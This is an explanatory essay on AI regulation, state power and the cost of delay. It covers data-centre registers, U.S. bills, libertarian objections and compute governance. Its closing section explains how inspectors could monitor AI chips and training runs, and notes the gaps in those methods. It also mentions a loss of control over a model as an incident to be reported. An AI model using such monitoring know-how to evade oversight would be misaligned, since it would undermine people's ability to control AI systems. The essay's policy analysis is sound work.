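# AI regulation, state power and the cost of delay

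## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is over how far governments should control the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and what would be lost if they did. Many researchers and some politicians think the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Some of them want binding rules on the companies that build these systems, and others want a pause (a deliberate halt or slowdown). Their opponents mostly make one of two objections. The first is that strict rules would threaten liberty, because a government would need powers of surveillance and control to enforce them and might never give those powers up. The second is that if AI can speed up medicine and science, every year of delay means lost lives and discoveries.

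### A register of data centres

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* contains one of the most modest rules anyone has proposed. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, introduced the bill with four colleagues in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The rule would have required anyone who owned a large enough data centre to report its location and owner to a new office in the Department of Commerce.

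Whether a building is large enough to go on the register depends on its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations. The bill set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching it takes tens of thousands of AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors very different from the chips in phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the price of one well-known type, the H100, at $40,000. A building on the register would therefore hold about a billion dollars' worth of chips, or more.

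The register was meant to track frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers need a threshold for these models too, and the 2024 bill set it at 10²⁶ operations over a model's entire training. A data centre exactly at the register's threshold, running at full capacity, would perform that many in about eleven and a half days. Such thresholds quickly become outdated. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, give the example of a Californian bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best systems of the day.

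A safety advocate would call the register mild and probably want more. The AI 2040 plan, a proposal for joint American and Chinese limits, contains much stronger chip rules. The Astral Codex Ten post defends those rules and compares them to the ones on controlled medicines. Factories that make Xanax or Adderall register with the American government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies face similar duties. Doctors and patients find the system maddening, but most other people never notice it.

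A civil libertarian would worry that officials could use the register's addresses to enforce other parts of the bill. The same U.S. Senate text lets an official forbid the release of a model that poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and anyone who knowingly released it anyway could go to prison for up to ten years. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) addresses this kind of worry by requiring that any government action restricting the lawful use of computing be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. But the Act binds only state and local government in Montana, and a duty merely to report an address probably falls outside it, because such a duty doesn't restrict what owners do with their machines. So even the statute that civil libertarians hold up as a model might allow a register like Romney's, and their case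 against the register has to rest on what it could lead to.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have a different concern. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and, as Fortune (2023) reported, called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But a form with two boxes seems unlikely to slow AI much. Winter and Bullock estimated that the whole burden of a more demanding reporting rule, proposed by the Biden administration, would be about five companies each sending one email every few months. The AI companies asked for changes to the details but didn't oppose the idea, and the proposal failed for other reasons, after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Accelerationists can still object to the register as a first step towards permits and queues, but that is a forecast about politics, rather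 similar to the civil libertarian's.

Real people's views are more mixed than these three. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, though outsiders tend to see two camps. Many people fear both an uncontrolled AI and an uncontrolled government.

### What "Orwellian" means here

Critics of chip rules have called them an "Orwellian dystopia". The adjective comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which combines surveillance of private life through screens in people's homes, control of information by a ministry that rewrites old newspapers, and a ruling party that nobody can remove. People who call AI rules Orwellian often mean only one of the three, so it helps to ask which.

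The data-centre register involves a little surveillance of companies and their buildings. A government that could read everyone's chatbot conversations would have far more surveillance, much closer to the kind Orwell described. A government that decided which models people may use, or what those models may output, would control information even if it watched nobody. Power that cannot be removed is the most serious of the three and the hardest to identify from the text of a bill, because it depends on whether courts, elections and rival institutions could still undo what the bill sets up. The extreme case is lasting tyranny, an oppressive political order that nobody can overthrow or reform.

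### From safety reports to research bans

The lightest rules require developers to disclose information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, covering its intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. Developers would also have to tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours, and tell the police within 24 hours if somebody's life were in danger.

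A know-your-customer rule requires sellers to identify their customers, much as banks must. Under the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, companies selling AI chips or renting out compute to foreigners would have had to record the customer's name, internet address, ultimate owner and place of use. Licences are stricter because an official can refuse them. A bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to requiring a licence. It would force the most powerful developers to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

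The AI 2040 plan includes inspection of data centres and remote shut-off of chips. Formal proposals to ban training runs or research itself are rarer. Winter and Bullock oppose such bans and see no realistic chance of a treaty against frontier AI development in the near future.

| Measure | What the state learns | What the state can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | A company's own account of its models, which everyone else can read too | Nothing directly, though it can fine a company for silence or lies |
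| Incident reporting | That something has gone wrong, within days | Nothing directly |
| Know-your-customer rule | Who buys AI chips or rents compute, and where they use it | Particular sales, if a further rule lets it block them |
| Licence | Whatever an applicant has to prove | Any company or model it turns down |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips a site holds, how secure they are and, with extra checks, what they are computing | The work of a site that fails |
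| Remote shut-off of chips | Very little | Everything running on those chips, at once |
| Ban on training runs | Where large runs could take place, since it has to look for them | New models above the limit, but not the use of old ones |
| Ban on research | What researchers are working on | The work itself, including work on paper |

The order is only rough, since someone who mainly fears surveillance would sort the list differently from someone who mainly fears raw government power. With remote shut-off, a government can stop almost everything but learns almost nothing. With a know-your-customer rule, it learns a great deal but can stop very little.

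Labels can also mislead. Under the "registration" section of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, no large developer may build or run a frontier model without a current statement on file. This resembles a licence, since it is a prohibition with an exception, but officials would have no power to reject a complete and truthful form. The bill also contains much heavier measures than its emphasis on transparency suggests. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Each renewal of a final order would need a fresh finding, and the developer could go to court.

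AI is harder to regulate when developers release open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model privately, and nobody can recall it. A state that wants to stop such a model has to act before publication or inspect what people run on their own machines, and that kind of inspection begins to justify the comparisons to Orwell.

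### Two separate objections

People who object that AI regulation threatens liberty often also object that it delays development. The two objections are easy to confuse, but a rule can threaten liberty without slowing anything. For example, a law requiring chatbot companies to pass suspicious conversations to the police would take some privacy from hundreds of millions of users without delaying any laboratory's next model.

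Some bills could also delay data centres without giving the government any new information about anyone's computing. One of these, which the House of Representatives passed in September 2026, tells state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Higher costs could well mean fewer data centres, or later ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) gives the vote as 417 to 3, although Senate Democrats later blocked the measure. That same week, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress expected no early vote on regulating AI itself. Another pending bill would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact each year, and the government would publish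 the reports. This would come close to a public register of large data centres, created for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

The two objections are separate, so answering one does not answer the other. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". If she is right, that answers the accelerationists' objection, but it does not address concerns about what a future Secretary of Commerce might do with emergency orders.

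### Three quantities

Judging a rule as a whole requires weighing the risk from AI, the risk from the state, and the cost of delay against each other.

Risks from AI vary enormously in severity. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars of property. Many advocates of a pause are concerned with existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some of the disagreement about rules is about which of these risks the rules are meant to address, since a power that seems excessive for the first may seem too weak for the second.

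The risk from the state ranges from petty abuse, such as an official punishing a company over a political quarrel, to lasting tyranny. The cost of delay is the benefits people lose when a technology arrives later than it could have. Some of those benefits are forms of safety. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so a delay could raise the risk of catastrophe as well as lower it.

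Existing proposals weigh only some of the relevant benefits and risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Their assessment would not include the risk from the state, which the bill addresses separately through expiry dates and court reviews that limit emergency orders.

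Two posts from November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI risk, show how far apart the estimates can be. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) holds that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule beside those of regulating too little. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) replies in effect that never building superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would be worse than running a moderate existential risk. Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause would end, because a ten-year delay would lose far less than giving up everything AI could ever have brought. Grace thinks there is little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time. wolajacy thinks that progress depends on a wave of investment, and that once the money has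 gone elsewhere it will be very hard to bring back.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. The person-affecting view judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. It gives full weight to a patient who dies next year while a pause in AI development delays a cure, and no weight to someone who might be born in the year 3000.

People who take the impersonal view judge a choice by all the lives it makes possible, including those of people not yet born. To them, a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations.

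People can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whose lives should count, so the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence has to specify whose lives it counts. Tyranny is bad whether we count only people alive today or future people too, because it harms those who live through it. But only the impersonal view, which counts future people equally, gives full weight to the added harm of a tyranny that lasts for centuries.

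## Why do libertarians expect AI rules to enlarge state power?

Libertarians want a government that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. A register of data centres barely conflicts with that, so to argue against such rules they have to explain how a small power over AI would grow into a large one. They offer at least six explanations, some much stronger than others.

### Vague terms

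Rules on frontier AI depend on phrases such as "catastrophic risk", and officials would decide what they mean. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in the video essay *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). The Pentagon had just labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel thought that a law that used the vocabulary of AI safety would hand "a fully loaded bazooka to a future power hungry leader". An official could forbid a model's release by calling it deceptive for telling users that tariffs are misguided, or could label a model a threat to national security because it refused to help with surveillance.

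The FRONTIER Act is narrower than these examples suggest. Criticism of tariffs could never cause the casualties or property damage that its definition of catastrophic risk requires. But officials would have much more latitude in applying that definition, because they would have to judge whether a model could contribute to such a disaster with little past experience to check their judgment against. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, during the Cold War, established levels of risk that society accepted. Governments have no comparable agreement on AI.

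Stricter proposals tend to be vaguer. Some would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a ban would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. If it did, many engineers would be violating it, and officials could choose which of them to pursue.

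Vague rules can also weaken a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines "serious incident" only for "AI systems", which it treats as separate from models. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains, the whole duty depends on that missing definition. Without it, a company with good lawyers might report very little.

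Patel's best evidence comes from outside AI. The National Security Agency used the Patriot Act of 2001 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some of them might be relevant to a later investigation, and a secret court approved this. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it, and Congress ended it. Courts did constrain the agency, but only about nine years after the first secret order, and they might never have done so without a leak.

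American judges have since become stricter with agencies. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Under the Court's "major questions doctrine", an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. *Working with Statutes*, a law review article, criticises both developments for taking too much policymaking away from agencies. An official who stretched "catastrophic risk" to cover an opinion about tariffs would probably lose in court, if the company dared to sue. Patel lists other forms of pressure that are harder to fight in court. The federal government issues permits for power generation, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the big technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and funding.

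Supporters of licensing answer that governments already license dangerous industries without becoming tyrannies. Anthropic has suggested nuclear energy and financial regulation as models for governing the most advanced AI. American history suggests that the risk of abuse depends heavily on what the industry produces. Congress requires reactors to give the public "adequate protection" and never defined the phrase, yet presidents have not used it to silence their critics. Broadcasters hold licences under an equally loose "public interest" standard, and during the Watergate scandal allies of Richard Nixon challenged the licences of television stations owned by the Washington Post's parent company, though the company kept its stations. AI models answer questions about politics, so they are more like television stations than reactors, and this considerably strengthens Patel's argument.

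Marc Andreessen goes further, arguing that people who back AI oversight cannot consistently object when the state coerces Anthropic. The podcaster Robert Wiblin rejects this, and he seems right, since a person can support a police force and still oppose a wrongful arrest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for new thinking on both public safety regulation and the balance of power between state and society. Patel objects instead that the safety community has been naive about who will eventually hold the powers it asks for.

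### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in jumps, especially during the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it shrank, but never to its old size, so the process worked like a ratchet. Higgs attributed this partly to ideology, because people who had lived with a new government power came to think it normal. According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, the US government of the 1980s was three to six times its size in 1900 by conventional measures.

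Juan Londono, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar prediction about AI. He expects that if the Trump administration abandons its light-touch approach to regulation now, it will impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive.

Headcounts only weakly support Higgs. Hall and Yonk report that the federal government employed 1.9 million people in 1950 and 3 million in 2024, while state and local payrolls grew far faster. The population more than doubled, so there are now fewer federal employees per resident. But Higgs cared more about authority than payrolls, and a statute can give one official enormous authority without adding staff.

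Emergency powers sometimes outlast the emergency, but not always. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep factories supplying the Korean War, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than two decades. But when President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to head off a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

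The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have had this problem in mind when they made its emergency orders expire unless renewed on the basis of a new finding. The yearly renewals after 2001 show how routine such findings can become, though a developer with a blocked model would at least have a financial reason to contest them.

Higgs's theory is also an argument for early rules. If governments seize power mainly during crises, a country with no AI law may give officials far more power in its first AI disaster than a country that already has a modest law. Libertarians who expect such a disaster might therefore prefer to write the law before it happens.

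### What regulators cannot know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could plan an economy well, because the knowledge it needs exists only as "dispersed bits" held by millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which vessel is half empty, and a farmer knows which field is dry. Prices let other people act on such facts without anyone collecting them in one place.

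Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has applied this style of argument to technology for more than a decade. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he attacks a "precautionary mindset". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him defining that mindset by its constant "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". In R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery and warns that a government with a share in AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He was answering proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's, under which the public would own half of the largest AI companies. The argument works well against public ownership, but it doesn't transfer easily to safety rules.

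The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* tries to apply this argument to AI, on the ground that regulators cannot know "what AI should become". They surely can't. But a rule against releasing a model that helps amateurs make nerve gas requires knowledge only of nerve gas and that model, and it leaves people free to build other kinds of AI.

*The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, published in The Daily Economy, gives the fullest account of how markets might do the regulator's job. According to the article, users send billions of queries and millions of corrections, and a company whose product misleads or harms people must fix it or lose customers. No oversight board, it argues, could match that flow of information. This fairly describes what happens when a chatbot gives bad advice, but it assumes that harms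 are visible and that the company can learn from them in time. A pandemic would kill people who had never been customers, and it might leave little opportunity for corrections. The article also concedes that governments regulated nuclear weapons successfully for three-quarters of a century.

Knowledge about frontier AI is also far less dispersed than knowledge about farms and ships. A few companies train the models and hold the test results, so a regulator can learn a lot by asking them, which is the purpose of incident reporting. Regulators can gather wider knowledge through public consultation. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, American agencies must invite comments on draft rules partly because of the problem Hayek identified.

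Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument altogether. This would not reassure libertarians, because a state that could process enough information to plan an economy could also track everyone in it.

Some scholars would keep rules flexible to allow for what regulators don't know. The law professor Cary Coglianese, in remarks reported in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, prefers leashes to guardrails, with a human supervisor who lets the technology explore and pulls it back when necessary. But this gives the supervisor a great deal of discretion, which is what Patel fears. Libertarians who raise both objections leave regulators few options, because they doubt that regulators can foresee enough to write fixed rules and don't trust them to apply flexible ones.

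Thierer's favourite warning is nuclear power. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says Americans have "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. That is an overstatement, since reactors still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity, but construction of new ones did almost stop for decades. If strict licensing was the cause, the public lost cheap electricity and perhaps cleaner air, but the state did not become tyrannical. The example supports the objection about delay rather than the one about state power.

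### Capture by the largest companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies seek out rules and shape them for their own benefit, often to keep competitors out. Critics of AI licensing think they saw this at a Senate hearing in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, encouraged Congress to license advanced models. According to The Daily Economy's article, the head of Stability AI, a smaller company, warned that licensing would entrench the leading companies. The article also blames federal licensing of the airwaves for decades of stagnant television under three national networks, which ended when cable arrived.

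The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Yet Congress still hasn't created the licensing regime that Altman requested. Senator Elissa Slotkin, quoted by the writer Molly White, blames this on a lack of understanding and the arrival of "really big political money tied to A.I.", which makes senators afraid to take political risks. On this account, the industry's money has been blocking rules. That may still be regulatory capture, but blocking rules does not enlarge the state.

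Several proposals also apply only to the largest developers or models. A start-up below the threshold would not have to file anything, though it would face the costs as it grew.

The link between capture and state power is more indirect. Rules that reduce competition leave a government with fewer companies to pressure, and some people already see the small number of leading companies as the real problem. Patel doubts that more competition would help. He expects open models to match the frontier after about twelve months, so even if every leading company refused to help an official run a surveillance programme, the official could then use an open model.

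### Is a licence a form of censorship?

If releasing a model requires a licence, the developer can't publish it until an official agrees. American lawyers call this kind of restriction prior restraint when a government applies it to speech, and judges view it with more suspicion than almost any punishment after publication. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared needing permission to train a model to needing a licence to write code.

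In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, which in practice covered posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges sided with him, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. But the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the decision never became binding. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

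These cases protect less than the slogan "code is speech" implies. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. Their reasoning depended on people reading and writing source code, but nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because Congress had targeted the program's function, not its expression. A ban on releasing a model that can design pathogens would have much the same justification.

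The words a model produces might have a better claim to protection, since users have a right to receive information. The law here is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Judges have occasionally allowed prior restraint even of material that is clearly speech. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor went to court promptly and carried the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first and leave the developer to challenge it. If courts treated models like films, they could strike down that procedure.

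The First Amendment gives the most protection in the kind of case Patel imagines, where an official blocks a model for criticising tariffs. That would punish a viewpoint, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use regulatory threats to suppress views they dislike. American courts would probably accept a narrow safety licence but strike down an openly political one. A disguised political decision would be harder to detect, and people in many other countries could not count on similar protection.

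### A world authority

In the autumn of 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world. According to newspaper reports based on leaked recordings, Thiel suggested that such a figure would take power today by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI, as an example.

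The political argument doesn't depend on the theology. If one country bans dangerous AI, developers can move to another, so a ban has to be global. Enforcing a global ban requires an authority that can overrule governments that break it. People living under a bad national government can sometimes flee abroad or hope for outside help, but under a world government there would be no other country to flee to or get help from. Thierer also opposes a global AI regulator. In an interview he described on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he discussed how one would threaten our safety.

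Nuclear weapons are the obvious test of whether international control of a technology leads to a world state. Inspectors from an international agency visit nuclear sites in most countries, under a treaty that national governments enforce with sanctions and threats. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb within about a decade. Today nine have it, and there is no world state. But the treaty did not stop North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

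The world has survived North Korea getting the bomb, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that failed even once would be useless, and the pressure for a stronger authority would be much greater. Thiel's prediction therefore depends on how dangerous AI is. People who share his doubts and think the danger is moderate can settle for an imperfect treaty. His argument is harder to answer for the people he attacks, who think one breach would be fatal and so have to explain how they would stop every breach without a world government.

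Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. A state can gain a good deal of power from AI even if it passes no safety rules.

### The state as a user of AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a pair of essays in 2026 called *Misalignment by design*, whose main theme is that AI rules will enlarge state power. The institute also published a report of the same title by Wayne Crews, who considers the greatest threat from AI to be political. AI makes it easier to collect information, monitor people and predict their behaviour. The essays describe these abilities as potentially liberating in private use and voluntary dealings, but as a new means of control when a government has them.

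Patel estimates that running one frame from each of America's roughly 100 million surveillance cameras through an open model every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes a thousand tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and a price of ten cents per million tokens. If prices fell tenfold a year, as he assumes, the cost would drop to $300 million within two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of connecting the cameras and acting on what they show, but a government could afford even a bill several times larger.

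The Competitive Enterprise Institute also warns that governments can control AI through infrastructure and money. Data centres, power supplies and transmission lines can become choke points for everything that depends on them. A government that finances AI will try to shape it through grants, procurement and informal guidance that never appear in any list of regulations, which the institute calls "regulatory dark matter". The institute also opposes plans to share out AI's profits, which it thinks would make people dependent on officials. It suspects that politicians who attack data centres want to control them rather than stop them.

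Much of this concerns subsidies and welfare, and has little to do with whether a developer should report a dangerous model. The essays recommend property rights, liability and ordinary law instead of a new regulator. Such private law would do little to stop a police force from buying an AI system and using it on the public. Patel shares much of the institute's fear, but he wants laws that forbid particular destructive uses of AI and restrict how the government itself may use it.

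### Locking in the wrong order

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes AI risk more seriously than most critics of regulation. In an interview Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent and called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. He still opposes ambitious rules for now because "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices shape later ones and become hard to reverse. For example, lawmakers might focus on rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. They might regulate models by the compute used to train them when regulating companies would be better, or set up an agency that AI interests then capture.

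Unlike the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Ball worries a lot about private power. He says an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem", and compares it to South Korea, where a few families control much of the economy. Open models might distribute power more widely, and a badly designed law could eliminate them before anyone knew whether they were needed. He admits that open models might be a terrible idea.

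Waiting can also entrench power. If Ball's giant company emerged while lawmakers were still studying the technology, it would be at least as hard to dislodge as a bad agency and would have more money for lobbying. His argument supports choosing rules that are easy to reverse over permanent institutions, but it doesn't support having no rules, and he doesn't claim it does. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after a new generation of reasoning models impressed him. He also backs transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, and thinks markets and insurance may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes.

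Ball sees the pursuit of certainty as the greatest threat to liberty. If someone tries to build an open model for making a bioweapon, he says, the state cannot be sure of stopping them, and trying to be sure would bring "massive government intrusion into private life". He would make responsible development easy for most people and accept that a few malicious people will not be stopped from building such models. He would rely on ordinary intelligence work, screening by DNA synthesis companies, and early detection of outbreaks to protect against those few.

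## What would a government have to monitor to enforce limits on frontier AI?

How far a state would have to intrude depends on the limit it wants to enforce. Most proposals start with hardware because anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model, whereas AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. Thousands of chips running together also use enough electricity to be noticeable. To enforce a limit, a government would need to find the chips, register their owners, check what the large clusters are computing, and act on any breach. Checking the computations could require a great deal of personal information, although finding and registering the chips requires little.

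### Finding and registering the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022. A register of AI chips could therefore leave out almost every computer in the world. The paper, some of whose nineteen authors then worked at OpenAI, explores the idea of an international register that would give each chip its own identifier and track it from manufacture to disposal.

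Owners can move chips after registering them, so some researchers want chips to confirm where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, cites an estimate that this system would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

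Chips that companies bought before the register existed are harder to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, mandatory reporting and tips from employees. This information would cover chipmakers, dealers and the owners of data centres, but not people who use chatbots.

Many AI developers rent their chips, so the register would also have to cover companies that rent large numbers of them. Cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. A know-your-customer rule would require them to record the identity of their biggest customers too. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million in 2024, which rules out individuals, start-ups and university laboratories. They acknowledged that a fixed threshold could cover much more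 of the industry as companies used more compute.

### Checking what a cluster is doing

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Inspectors at a nuclear site, by contrast, can measure how enriched the uranium is.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a hash of those weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would later pick chips at random,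 read the hashes and ask for the matching records. To check that a record was genuine, they would have parts of the training repeated on a computer that both sides trusted.

Inspecting a random sample of chips keeps the work manageable. Shavit imagined a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations. Finishing that run in a month takes about 1,300 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has roughly a one in 8,000 chance of holding evidence of it. If inspectors check *s* chips, the chance that they miss all the evidence is about (1 − 1/8,000)ˢ, which falls to 10 per cent when *s* is a little under 19,000. Checking that many chips each month comes to some 230,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

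The scheme would still expose developers, but less than a normal audit would, because inspectors would never handle the model or its training data directly. Shavit left out personal computers and wrote that policing them "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

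Sastry and colleagues were franker about the risks, calling compute governance "a double-edged sword". People now do almost everything through computers, so a government that monitors computation might learn almost anything about them. Records of who computes what would attract thieves. Central control over chips could help a government suppress dissent, or help large companies capture the regulator. They cited Adam Thierer of R Street on both privacy and power. They wrote that monitoring workloads with the techniques of 2024 would probably be too intrusive for rival countries to accept.

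Their safeguards were to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, to use privacy-preserving technology, and to reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. They also wanted regulators to review thresholds at least once a year, and legislators to write protections such as judicial review into law. A government could later drop any of these except perhaps the technology, if engineers built it so that inspectors never received the private data.

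Much of the research since then has been on building that technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Whatever the method, inspectors need to know whether the work a chip owner declares obeys the rules, and whether the owner is running anything undeclared.

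*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to detect undeclared work. The inspector would save a hash and a timestamp for all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If asked later, the owner would have to show that the declared work matches the saved hashes. The inspector could then be confident that nothing else ran there, and wouldn't need to keep a readable copy of the traffic. But the method doesn't show whether the declared work was allowed.

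Another design would seal a second processor in with the AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that governments could limit these processors to the data centres that train the most powerful models, although they would then learn nothing about other data centres.

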